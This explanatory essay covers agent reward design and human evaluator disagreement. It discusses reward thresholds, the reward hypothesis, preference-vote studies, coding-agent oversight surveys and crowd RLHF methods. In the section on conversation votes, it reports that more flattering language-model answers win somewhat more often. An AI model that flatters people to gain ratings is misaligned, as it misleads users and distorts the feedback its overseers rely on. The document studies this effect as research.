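For an agent that starts with a task reward of 150 and has a threshold of 110, the style weight begins at its maximum. It falls to half when the task reward drops to 130, and to zero at 110. If the task reward recovers, the style weight rises again.

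Microsoft Research reports runs with five thresholds, from 150 down to 110. In each run the task reward started at 150 and fell to about the threshold, where the scheduler held it. The lower the threshold, the farther the agent stayed from the walls on average. At a threshold of 150 the agent could not give up any task reward, and it failed to move away from the walls.

A threshold is easier for a designer to interpret than a ratio because it describes something observable. If the agent loses one point per second, a threshold of −15 means "reach the goal within 15 seconds". Aytemiz and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who should finish within 30 seconds and otherwise drive as recklessly as possible. A designer can check such a limit with a stopwatch, and the limit stays the same if an engineer rescales the style reward. But this advantage depends on a task reward in meaningful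 units. The experiment's thresholds, from 150 to 110, were in reward points that only roughly corresponded to time.

The scheduler still trains on a weighted sum at every moment, and no weight makes Middle the best route. With the three routes and a limit of 15 seconds, the style weight is high while the agent takes Direct, because the agent has time to spare. If that weight is high enough, training moves the agent to Central, which is too slow, so the weight falls to zero and training moves the agent back to Direct. The navigation agent could choose among many intermediate paths, and its task reward stayed near each threshold, so it may not have had this problem.

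Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this for methods that raise a weight when the agent misses a requirement and lower it when the agent exceeds it. Under certain assumptions, an agent that acts while its weights keep changing will meet the requirements on average over time and come close to the best possible result. But if a developer stops the process, the policy at that point may not be good. They therefore keep adjusting the weights after training, which requires a policy that takes the weights as input.

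Researchers now use constraints of this kind on physical robots. In *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, Wen, Li and He (2025) teach robots to move naturally from recorded demonstrations. These demonstrations are often incomplete or unrealistic, and copying them too closely makes the robot worse at its task. Their method maximises similarity to the demonstrations as long as task performance stays close to its best, automatically adjusting the weight between the two. They report that this kept task performance robust and reproduced the style closely on several robots.

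Unlike a weight, a limit gives no credit for time saved below it, so the agent will use all the time it is allowed for even a tiny gain in style. Under a limit of 20 seconds, a fourth route that takes 20 seconds and has a style score of 9.1 would beat Central, although it takes two seconds longer and gains only a tenth of a point. With a weight, any k above 0.05 would rank Central higher. A designer can combine the two methods by setting a limit and adding a small penalty for each second used within it, but must then choose a weight again.

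The limit also depends on who sets it. Of the original three routes, Direct is best with a limit of 12 seconds, Middle with 15, and Central with 20. Designers who disagree about the pace of a game can now state their disagreement in seconds, which makes it easier to discuss, but the scheduler can use only one limit.

### Can one number express everything wanted of an agent?

These practical difficulties rest on an older dispute about whether a single reward can express every goal. In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one numerical reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, claimed that pursuing a reward in a rich environment could give rise to abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence. They distinguish this claim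 from the reward hypothesis in a footnote, but they also say that one reward can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives.

Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted combinations restrict which solutions an agent can find. The three routes show that they are right about weighted sums, but a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of style and seconds. Suppose the designer awards the style points in full and subtracts 5 points once, when the elapsed time passes 15 seconds. Direct then scores 2, Middle 5 and Central 4, so Middle wins. The agent needs the elapsed time as an input, but it still maximises a single reward.

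Vamplew and colleagues mention strict priorities, in which one aim always comes first and the next only breaks ties, such as avoiding collisions before anything else and then moving with style. No single number can represent such an ordering in full. If a collision subtracts 1,000 points, an extra risk of one in 10,000 lowers the expected score by 0.1, and the agent will accept it for a style gain of 0.2. A larger penalty makes the agent more cautious, but it will still accept a small enough risk for the same gain. How much this matters depends on whether anyone really holds such a preference, since people who say that safety comes first still accept the risk of driving to the cinema.

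Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a preference must be like for a single reward to express it. Given their reading of the hypothesis, it holds if and only if the preference satisfies five conditions. The first four come from the theory of rational choice that von Neumann and Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

| Condition | What it requires | A wish that breaks it |
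|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two behaviours can be compared, even if the verdict is "equally good" | A designer sees no way to compare a graceful character with a funny one |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't run in a circle | Calm over funny, funny over fierce, fierce over calm |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't reverse their order | Style as high as possible with an average time of at most 15 seconds |
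| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst option is exactly as good as the one in between | No extra risk of collision for any gain in style |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories only scales the preference between them by a discount factor | A character should pass the second wall on the opposite side from the first |

The wish in the last row fails because the reward depends only on the latest step, while the value of passing on the left depends on what the agent did earlier. Bowling and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure and point out that extending the state can resolve it. Here, the state would need to include which side the agent chose before.

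A 15-second limit on average time is a more serious case because, unlike the same limit on each run, it doesn't fit into a single reward. Suppose a designer wants the most stylish behaviour within that average. Middle is acceptable and Central is not, so the designer prefers Middle. Now suppose a coin flip decides between the chosen route and Direct. Using Middle gives an average time of 12.5 seconds and an average style score of 3.5, while using Central gives 14 seconds and 5.5. Both are within the limit, so the designer now prefers Central. A single reward can't produce this reversal, because it would give each route a fixed expected value, and adding the same chance of Direct to both wouldn't change their order. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal to show that constraints on averages don't always fit their definition of a goal.

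Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on whether one finds the reversal reasonable. Someone who accepts the independence condition will say that the designer's preference is incoherent, since the coin flip gives no new information about either route. The designer can answer that an average limit is a budget, so time saved on a quick run can be used on a slow one. That answer is reasonable for the delivery robot, which has a daily quota. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, accordingly says that the truth of the hypothesis depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

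Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, put more weight on completeness, one of the five conditions that Abel also worked on. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as length or mass. Happiness and justice may be similarly incomparable, yet anyone who writes a reward has already assumed they can be compared. The three researchers recommend knowing what the conditions rule out and staying open to other ways of describing goals, including constraints, but they don't conclude that researchers should give up rewards.

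Even if a single reward exists, nobody may be able to write it down. Aytemiz and colleagues make this more modest argument when they say that one formula is an inefficient way to capture everything designers care about. Vamplew and colleagues add that separate rewards make an agent easier to correct. After an accident, an engineer can see which aim the agent gave up for which other and what a different trade-off would have done, whereas one combined number shows only that the chosen action scored highest. These arguments would hold even if every designer's preferences met all five conditions.

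### Several aims and several people

All five conditions concern the preferences of one person. In the version of the theorem that applies to a trained agent, Bowling and colleagues assume a designer who ranks the possible outcomes. Their example is an automated taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. The designer may find it hard to say how much delay a small gain in safety is worth, but can compare some trips and arrive at an answer.

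One designer may have k = 0.5 and want the Central route, while another has k = 1.5 and wants Direct. Both designers' preferences are coherent and satisfy the five conditions, so for each designer there is a reward that expresses those preferences exactly. However, the theorem doesn't provide a single reward that expresses both designers' preferences, or a reason to use one designer's reward rather than the other's.

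Vamplew and colleagues use both situations to argue for multiple rewards, noting that a self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy and expected harm, and that people disagree about ethics. Separate scores for style and time help with the first problem, because one person can compare the available trade-offs before choosing. They don't solve the second, because the two designers can agree on every score in the table and still choose different routes. Representing their disagreement requires a separate score for each person, and reaching a decision also requires a rule for combining those scores.

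The parents with the tablet differ in the same way, and each could state a limit on the number of questions. The parent who wants to finish before dinner might allow none, and the other might allow three. A scheduler could train an agent to respect either limit.

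## How far evaluators differ

The two parents and the two designers are invented, so real evaluators might agree more than they do, but counting votes isn't enough to find out. Suppose one agent wins 60 of 100 comparisons against another. Perhaps 60% of evaluators always prefer it and the rest never do, in which case a developer could offer a choice of agents. Perhaps everyone prefers it only for certain tasks, such as urgent ones, which make up 60% of the sample. The developer could then make the behaviour depend on the task. Or perhaps nobody has a firm view and the winner is a slightly better product, in which case it would make sense to give it to everyone.

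### Fifty thousand votes on conversations

*The State of HUMAINE* (2026) reports a large collection of such votes gathered by Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies and sells human data. Members of the public in the UK and the US talked to two anonymous language models about whatever mattered to them, then chose an overall winner and compared the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics. The run to June 2026 covers 51 models, 23,707 people and 50,769 votes in which the person picked a winner.

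Prolific tried to predict these choices from features of the conversations, such as length, structure and flattery, and from a language model's quality scores. The predictions were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting a language model read both conversations and name the winner changed accuracy by about one percentage point, even when the model was also given the person's reasons for earlier choices. The researchers also told a language model who had won, had it explain why, and turned its explanations into new features, which were scored without revealing the winner. Using these features made the predictions 1.4 points less accurate.

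Clear cases were easy to predict, and the measured difference in quality was more than twice as large in them as in close ones. Prolific concludes that people mostly agree on which answer is better when they pick a winner. The evidence is indirect, because each person judged their own two conversations. Two people who compared the same models had asked them different things, so their votes may differ because of the person, the topic or chance variation in the models' answers.

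What makes up the other 34% is also unclear, because nobody had judged the same comparison twice when the report appeared. A predictor that knows nothing about the individual would get 50% right on a set of close pairs where half the people firmly prefer one answer and half the other. It would also get 50% right on a set where everyone chooses at random. If the same people judged again, those in the first set would all repeat their choices, while those in the second would repeat them only half the time. Prolific plans to study repeat judgments and says it doesn't regard the 34% as mere noise.

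A single underlying factor explains 65% of the variation in people's five ratings. The company thinks it is probably no coincidence that this is so close to 66%, and cites it as further evidence that 66% is a natural ceiling. But the two figures measure different things, and there is no obvious reason for them to be equal, since guessing gives 50% accuracy but explains 0% of the variation. The 65% is more useful as a warning about the ratings, because it suggests that people mostly form one overall impression and fill in the separate scores to fit. A developer who asks for separate scores on task and style may therefore learn less than expected about the trade-off between them.

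### Kinds of judgement and kinds of people

For 48,864 of the votes, Prolific checked whether each of the four separate ratings agreed with the overall choice, was a tie or went against it. This gave three broad types of judgement:

| Type | Share of votes | Pattern of ratings | Likelihood of using the winner again (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | about 42% | None against the choice, at most one tie | 4.52 |
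| Focus | about 41% | Some agree with the choice, the rest are ties | 4.40 |
| Flip | about 17% | At least one against the choice | 4.27 |

A flip is a vote in which someone prefers one model overall but says the other was better in some respect. About one vote in six was a flip, and so an explicit trade-off. The people who cast these votes were slightly less keen to use the winner again, which a simple count of wins doesn't show.

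Part of this pattern comes from the individual evaluator. Among the 9,681 people with at least two comparisons, someone who had produced a particular pattern of ratings was on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to produce it again. Knowing a person's history also improved predictions of whether they would pick a winner or call a tie, from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It barely helped predict which model they would choose. These differences between people are real, but some may be differences in how they fill in forms. Someone who clicks the same side for every question will produce sweeps whatever they think of the models.

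In the report's most frequently compared pairs of models, a model's share of wins differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between types of judgement. This gap may not reflect different priorities among evaluators, because Prolific computes the types from the same ratings that accompany the vote. Suppose model A writes better and model B is more accurate. Votes in which only the style rating favoured the winner will mostly go to A, and votes in which only the task rating did so will mostly go to B. That would produce a large gap even if everyone had the same priorities and asked different questions. Prolific accepts that a type describes a judgement and can't predict one, and is now testing whether psychological questionnaires predict how participants judge.

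Demographics explained very little. The report's summary says that age, country, education and ethnicity together account for about 1% of how people judge, but in the detailed results that figure applies only to how much people write in optional comments. For the types of judgement, the association with demographics was about 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, and no group's share of any type was off by more than about a percentage point. Small average differences still add up over thousands of votes. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship, which Prolific describes as strong on substance, ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and GPT chat models, which it describes as stronger on style, ranked three to four places higher in the UK.

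Prolific sells human data, so it would benefit if developers decided they needed richer profiles of their evaluators than age and country. It also keeps the conversations private, partly to stop developers from training on them, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis from the start.

### Flattery, length and differences between products

Some of what looks like people's taste in the votes comes from differences between the models. Across all votes, Prolific found an odds ratio of 1.33 for flattery, which means that an answer one standard deviation more flattering than an otherwise evenly matched one would win about 57% of the time. When the researchers allowed for each model's general strength, the odds ratio fell to 1.12, a win rate of about 53%. So differences between models accounted for around 60% of the apparent reward for flattery.

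The figure for all votes together can be too high only if the models that flatter more also tend to win more. The report instead attributes this to weak models that happen to flatter, which can't be right as it stands, because weaker models would lose more often and make the figure too low. The smaller effect of 53% doesn't depend on the report's explanation.

Longer answers had no such advantage, with an odds ratio of 0.96 after the same correction. An answer that did more to achieve the person's goal had an odds ratio of 1.28, or about a 56% chance of winning. Prolific counted about 2.5 wins for more effective answers that didn't rely on length or flattery for every win by a less effective answer that was wordier or more flattering.

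More engaging answers still won more often after the researchers accounted for how well each answer achieved the goal (odds ratio 1.23). Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, received top marks for helpfulness and completeness but finished in the bottom half of the overall ranking. People found them careful and clinical. Language models assigned all of these content scores, so the results depend on how well those models can tell engagement from flattery.

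### Partners who get out of the way

A conversation partner mostly produces text, whereas an agent that acts can also get in a person's way. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people in the US play a game in which a human and an agent collect points by catching moving targets. Each person played with two of five agents, rated both and said which they preferred. They did this once with at most 5 targets on screen and once with at most 15. The agents used the same planning method but differed in how much they considered the player:

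| Agent | How it chooses targets | Preferred, few targets | Preferred, many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Goes for the most points, even if the player is after the same target | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves out targets that the player is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | As Omit, but stays in the half of the field away from the player | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | As Omit, but waits before starting a plan | 50% | 54% |
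| Bottom-Feeder | As Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

Every considerate agent beat Ignorant, winning 71% to 86% of the choices. Being considerate did little harm to team scores. With many targets, Omit's teams scored slightly higher than Ignorant's, though the difference wasn't statistically reliable. With few targets, Ignorant's teams scored highest and Omit's were close behind.

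Pairings of two considerate agents were mostly closer, and in ten of the twelve the more popular agent received no more than 71% of the choices. If Mayer and colleagues spread the participants evenly, only about 29 people judged each pairing at each setting, so the margin of error is around 18 points. A split of 57 to 43 between Omit and Divide could therefore reflect two groups of players with different preferences, or no real difference.

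The differences between tasks are clearer. Bottom-Feeder was the favourite when targets were scarce, because it left the valuable ones to the player. It fell to fourth place when targets were plentiful. Evaluators' tastes need not have changed, because there was then no good reason to chase low-value targets.

Mayer and colleagues also examined what predicted the choices. Neither the player's score nor the agent's had a noticeable effect, but people preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they also disliked agents that took targets they were already pursuing. These measurements predicted 62% of the choices, which is similar to the figure for conversations. Questionnaire answers predicted more than 80%, but this is less impressive because agreeing that "the bot and I were a team"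 is already close to saying which agent one prefers.

An older experiment by McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, varied agents' intentions and skill separately. In its game, two players collect coins in two colours. A player gains one point for each coin they collect, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. The researchers trained selfish agents and considerate ones, and made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its moves. In two studies, with 101 and 99 people, each participant played with all four agents, rated how warm and competent they seemed, and said which agent they preferred in every pair.

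Perceived warmth predicted these preferences better than participants' own scores did, even though participants were paid for every point. In the first study, the odds ratio was 2.23 for warmth and 0.78 for competence, so people tended to like an agent less if it seemed more competent. In a third study, 301 people chose whether to play another round with the same agent or alone. Warmth again predicted their choice, but competence had no significant effect.

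The dislike of competence seems less odd for the selfish agents. People preferred the clumsy one to the skilled one, quite possibly because the skilled one was better at taking their coins. McKee and colleagues say that the effect needs follow-up work. These are average reactions to four very different agents, so they reveal little about differences between people. Participants in the first study rated the same agent similarly on three separate occasions (consistency was 0.68 for "warm" and 0.57 for "competent", where 1 is perfect), but the agents differed so much that this could happen even if everyone held the same opinion of each. Participants also compared each pair of agents only once.

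### The same criterion, read in opposite ways

People can also cite the same quality and disagree about what it indicates. Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Navigates Like Me*, using agents that had to reach a target in a commercial video game. Two agents had learned only to arrive quickly, and they swung the camera wildly and ran into walls. A third also received penalties for these habits. All three took about 12 seconds to reach the target, so they differed little in efficiency.

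Judges recruited online watched six pairs of videos, each pair showing a human player and an agent, and decided which moved more like a human would in the real world. Everyone in the same study saw the same six pairs, so differences between their answers can't come from the task, as they can with private conversations. Fifty judges assessed each of the two plain agents, and the typical judge identified the human in five of six pairs. Another 92 assessed the third agent, and the typical judge did no better than chance.

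The judges also explained their choices, and Milani and colleagues sorted 395 of these explanations by the quality they mentioned. Smoothness made up about 40% of the reasons for calling movement human-like, both among judges who were usually right and among the rest. But the accurate judges more often described the human as smooth. The others more often cited smoothness as a sign of a machine, and seem to have expected an agent to move more perfectly than a person.

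Part of this contrast may come from the videos. The accurate judges came disproportionately from the study with a jerky agent, where the smoother player really was the human. But the researchers found no difference in the mix of reasons between the agents, so the videos are less likely to be the whole explanation. Judges also interpreted the wording of the question differently. Some pictured a person walking through a real place, where jumping from a height would cause injury, while others pictured someone at the controls, who might bump into a wall after looking away.

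These judges rated how human-like the movement was and didn't say which movement they would prefer in a game. But their answers suggest a difficulty in collecting style preferences, since two evaluators who both ask for "natural" movement may rank the same pair of videos in opposite order.

### Watching the work or checking the result

Users of coding agents differ in how closely they follow the work. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people, mostly software engineers, who had used such agents for more than a year. Most reviewed what the agent had done after it finished, while others watched intermediate steps when a task was ambiguous or risky. The researchers connect this to the difficulty of the task and the user's confidence, so the same person may well watch one task closely and leave the next alone. Even those who waited until the end wanted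 to know how the agent had worked, so the interviews don't show a split between people who care about the process and people who care only about the result. The researchers were designing a tool for inspecting agents' steps, which probably made them more alert to users who wanted one.

A larger survey has numbers. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, asked 242 developers in August and September 2026 who should do each of 19 activities. These are some of the answers from the 171 who used coding agents regularly:

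| Activity | Mainly or only the human | Both about equally | Mainly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgement that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Removing small imperfections near the end | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Implementing a change and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Building throwaway prototypes | 4% | 12% | 84% |

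Developers are close to agreement on the items at both ends of the table. They think a human should be responsible for what ships, and that an agent may build something nobody will keep. They split evenly three ways on reviewing a change. An agent that hands its work to a human for review would suit one third of these developers and slow down another third.

Respondents' answers differed much more by experience with agents than by country. Among the 69 developers who didn't regularly use coding agents, 59% gave implementation and testing mainly to the human, compared with 15% of regular users. People may come to trust agents by using them, or use them because they already trust them. Respondents in Germany, who made up 63% of those who named a country, differed from the others by no more than about a third of a point on a five-point scale. The survey provides better evidence of differences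 between people than the interviews do, but Ververs and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts and don't claim that the sample is representative. Each respondent also had their own software in mind, and reviewing a hospital system differs from reviewing a hobby project. Still, the researchers found that some wishes in the written answers were personal preferences with no engineering justification.

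In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had at least two annotators judge the same behaviour in each of 106 recordings of an agent using websites. Annotators judged the outcome by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and the process by how well the agent had carried out the steps, regardless of obstacles it couldn't control. An agent that chose the right product but was blocked by a login wall could therefore pass on process and fail on outcome.

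The annotators agreed less about processes than about outcomes. They gave different verdicts on about a fifth of the outcomes and just over a quarter of the processes (29 of 106). Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.57 for outcomes and 0.45 for processes, where 1 would be perfect. The figure for processes fell to 0.36 when Rosset and colleagues used the annotators' detailed scores and counted 0.8 or more as a pass. Some of that drop comes from the cut-off, because scores of 0.79 and 0.81 count as a disagreement.

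The annotators saw the same recordings and used the same criteria, so these differences are between people, though not necessarily in taste. After reading an automatic judge's reasons, annotators changed about 17% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always because the judge had pointed out a failure they had missed. The number of disagreements about process fell only from 29 to 28. The annotators may have held firmer views about process, or the judge may have given less convincing reasons. Even outcome verdicts are partly a matter of opinion, for example when a user asks for a table through Resy and the agent books it through OpenTable.

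### Where the disagreement lies

Across these studies, people agree widely when one option is clearly worse and much less when both do the job. Several researchers measured the difference between the options separately from the votes, so a case did not count as clear only because people agreed on it. Before anyone had chosen between the agents, Mayer and colleagues built one of them, Ignorant, to disregard the player. The ride-booking annotators agreed more often when the number of messages differed than when only the tool calls did. In the conversation data, the clear cases also had larger gaps in measured quality.

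Lasting differences in taste would matter most in close cases, but chance also has the most influence there. None of these researchers had the same people repeat the same comparison under unchanged conditions, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement would persist. The developer survey suggests that some of it would, since the even split over who should review a change is hard to explain as indecision between two similar answers.

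Close cases may also become more common as products improve. Prolific reports that the share of comparisons decided by surface qualities rose from 6.6% towards 9% between mid-2025 and 2026. It attributes the rise to more models doing about equally well on substance, not to worse models or shallower judges. A larger share of votes therefore depends on flattery and other matters of manner.

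## Which differences between evaluators should count

A table of votes doesn't show whether an agent won by flattering the evaluator or by asking a useful question. Developers who act on these votes need to know why evaluators disagreed, because some disagreements call for a correction and others for a different agent.

### Five reasons for a split vote

Suppose ten evaluators compare the two tablet agents, and six prefer the one that asks about the device first. The other four may have had very different reasons:

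| Source of disagreement | Why someone might prefer the agent that answers at once | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Error | They misread the conversation and thought the agent knew which tablet it was | More judgements, so that mistakes cancel out |
| Missing information | They don't know that the steps differ between tablets | Tell them and ask again |
| Underspecified task | They thought the parent wanted general instructions | State the task more clearly, or have the agent find out |
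| Stable taste | They understood everything and dislike being questioned | Count the preference, and look for a way to serve both groups |
| Harmful preference | They like that the agent never mentions how easily a child can switch the limit off | Decide whether to follow the preference at all |

The last row is a judgement about a preference's effects, while the others concern its origin, so a taste can be both stable and harmful.

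*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, groups the causes differently, by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotators. It also separates systematic variation, which a model can learn to predict, from random variation, which it can't. This distinction helps a developer predict votes but not decide which ones should count, because errors can be systematic too, as when an evaluator always mistakes confidence for accuracy.

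### Why a 60/40 split is ambiguous

The six votes in ten could come from a noisy population, where everyone finds the agents nearly equal and picks the one that asks with a probability of 60% (a score gap of 0.41 in the Bradley–Terry model). They could also come from a divided population, where 60% of people always want the agent to ask and 40% never do.

Adding voters won't show which population it is, since both give 60% however many people vote. Checking how often two people agree doesn't help either, because two people picked at random from either population give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

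Asking the same person twice does help, as it would with Prolific's votes. Here the noisy population would repeat its answers 52% of the time and the divided one always. Real populations probably lie in between. If half the people choose the asking agent 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the vote is again 60/40, and people repeat their answers 70% of the time. In general, if p is a person's own probability of choosing the asking agent,

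agreement with oneself = agreement with a stranger + 2 × variance of p

In the mixed population the variance is 0.09, which gives 0.52 + 0.18 = 0.70. The formula assumes that people judge afresh the second time. If they repeat their first answer from memory, they will look more divided than they are.

A developer who can't repeat questions can instead show each person several pairs that pose the same trade-off, provided the data record who judged what. With ten such pairs, only about 0.6% of people in the noisy population would choose the asking agent every time, compared with 60% of people in the divided one. But *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) points out that public preference datasets typically don't combine several judgements per pair with a record of who gave each one, and suggests cost as one reason.

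Consistency still doesn't prove that a preference is a matter of taste, because a person with a false belief will also give the same answer every time. Written reasons can help distinguish the two. "I didn't know the steps were different" suggests missing information, while "I hate being questioned" suggests taste. However, people may invent a reason after choosing, and Milani and colleagues' judges cited smoothness for opposite verdicts.

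A more direct test is to change what people know and see whether their judgements change. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) did this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw the car drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. All three groups then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove the same route legally, once faster and once more cautiously.

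People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015, 46 people per group). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each of these groups, the person who saw the crash has the more cautious average about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

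Two people who care equally about safety may still disagree about faster driving because they have different ideas of what the car can do. Accurate information about the car could reduce their disagreement and also improve the agent. In a simulated grid with a cliff, Dandekar and colleagues generated comparisons from evaluators who held different beliefs about how often the agent would move at random. An agent in full control of its moves scored 7.92 when the evaluators knew this, but 3.47 when they assumed that half its moves would be random. Correct beliefs usually gave the best result, but not always.

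### Methods that treat disagreement as error

Researchers who train agents with many evaluators often assume that dissent is a mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) wanted to stop contradictory labels from making the learned reward fluctuate. Their reward model turns each situation and action into a probability distribution, then turns a sample from that distribution into a reward. During training, a strong penalty pulls these distributions towards one fixed distribution. This keeps the rewards within a narrow range, so a few odd labels can distort them less. Xue, An and colleagues then combine the predictions of several such models, giving more weight to models whose distributions stay further from the fixed one, because they take that distance as a sign of confidence.

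Xue and colleagues tested the method with 100 scripted annotators per task, on simulated walking robots and robot arms. Each annotator had its own degree of randomness, short-sightedness and reluctance to choose between similar clips, and gave the opposite of its intended answer up to 20% of the time. They report that the method consistently outperformed existing ones.

But every annotator computed its answers from the same true reward. The annotators differed only in how accurately they applied that reward, so any answer that went against it was wrong by definition. Success in this test is good evidence that the method can handle careless labels, but almost no evidence that it can handle evaluators who want different things.

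Chhan and colleagues also started from one true reward in most of their experiments, but they kept track of who gave which answer. In their method, everyone judges every pair. A program then measures how closely each person's answers follow everyone else's and gives more weight to people who agree with others more. The idea is that independent mistakes rarely coincide, so people who often agree are probably right. (Technically, the weights are the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the answers.)

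In simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 people with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, the weighted vote made fewer mistakes than a simple majority about 90% of the time. The advantage was mostly below four percentage points and grew when some people were much less reliable than others. In a crowd chosen because the weighted vote was expected to do well, agents trained on its labels earned more reward than agents trained on majority labels in all three walking and running tasks. The benefit was minimal in a crowd where the two votes were about equally accurate.

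Chhan and colleagues then simulated real disagreement about how a one-legged robot should move. Of 15 simulated users, 11 wanted it to run forward fast and 4 wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 training steps, the weights separated the two groups at about zero. In a crowd of 150, split 110 to 40, a clustering program found two groups without being told how many to expect. Labels computed separately for each group it found matched what the majority wanted in every case and what the minority wanted about 99% of the time.

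The weights are useful for finding a minority, but they represent its preferences badly. A negative weight reverses a user's vote. This makes sense if the user is reliably wrong, because the opposite of their answer is then probably true. But if a user prefers higher jumps, choosing the higher jump counts as a vote against it. Computing separate labels avoids this.

After 100,000 steps, the weights no longer showed two groups. The users still had opposite priorities, but the robot had learned to do both, and attempts that were better at one were usually better at the other, so everyone preferred the same clips. A developer who finds no disagreement may have shown people the wrong pairs. At least some pairs have to contain a trade-off, such as a faster run against a higher jump, to reveal differences in taste.

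### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements between human annotators in two datasets of language model answers. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the answers in about 12,000 pairs. Excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, people disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one person who strongly preferred it.

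The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. A disagreement could have several causes. Leaving out those to do with refusals, they found:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
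| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift. One answer goes through the considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. In a HelpSteer2 example, a user asks the AI to pretend to be a database server. One answer describes the server, and the other shows a command prompt and waits. Clearer instructions would settle the database case but probably not the necklace case.

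Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. (They also found that standard reward models favour one answer almost as firmly when people disagree as when they agree.) Given the table, carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the splits. But the researchers assigned the causes by reading the examples, so the table doesn't show that the preferences are stable. Two answers may differ greatly in length without length deciding anyone's vote, and someone who wanted the short answer about necklaces might want a long one about a medical test. The cause can also be hard to identify. When three of the researchers labelled the same examples, their chance-corrected agreement was just below 0.6.

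Both collections are meant to identify the better answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead examined which answers were acceptable. Twenty people in Malaysia judged answers to 107 questions on subjects such as language, religion and work, with three answers per question. Three people marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a written reason. They could accept all three answers or none.

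In 79% of the questions, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. Chua and colleagues argue that picking one winner discards answers that people support, and that a forced choice can produce a winner even when people would have been happy with either option. The 60/40 split could also mean that almost everyone would accept both tablet agents and the choice between them matters little.

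The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers, and doesn't show that they agreed on which ones were good. They accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more majority-supported answers.

The written reasons are more informative. For a question about using Malay in a private company, all three people accepted an answer with practical workplace advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national language and business habits. The two answers could help people in different ways. But "acceptable" only means good enough, so the two parents in the tablet example might accept both agents while each still strongly prefers one.

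### Changing how people judge

Developers can also reduce disagreement by changing the question they ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people a simple delivery game in which players lose a point for every move, gain one for a coin and gain 50 for reaching the destination. Participants then compared short pieces of play.

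Two people who want the same thing from the game can reasonably answer such a comparison differently, simply because they interpret the question differently. Suppose one clip shows three moves away from the destination that pick up two coins, and the other shows three moves straight towards it. The detour scores −1 and the direct route −3, so someone who adds up the points in the clips prefers the detour. Someone who judges whether the moves were wise prefers the direct route, because the detour leaves the vehicle six moves further from the destination, and those extra moves will lose far more points than the coins earned.

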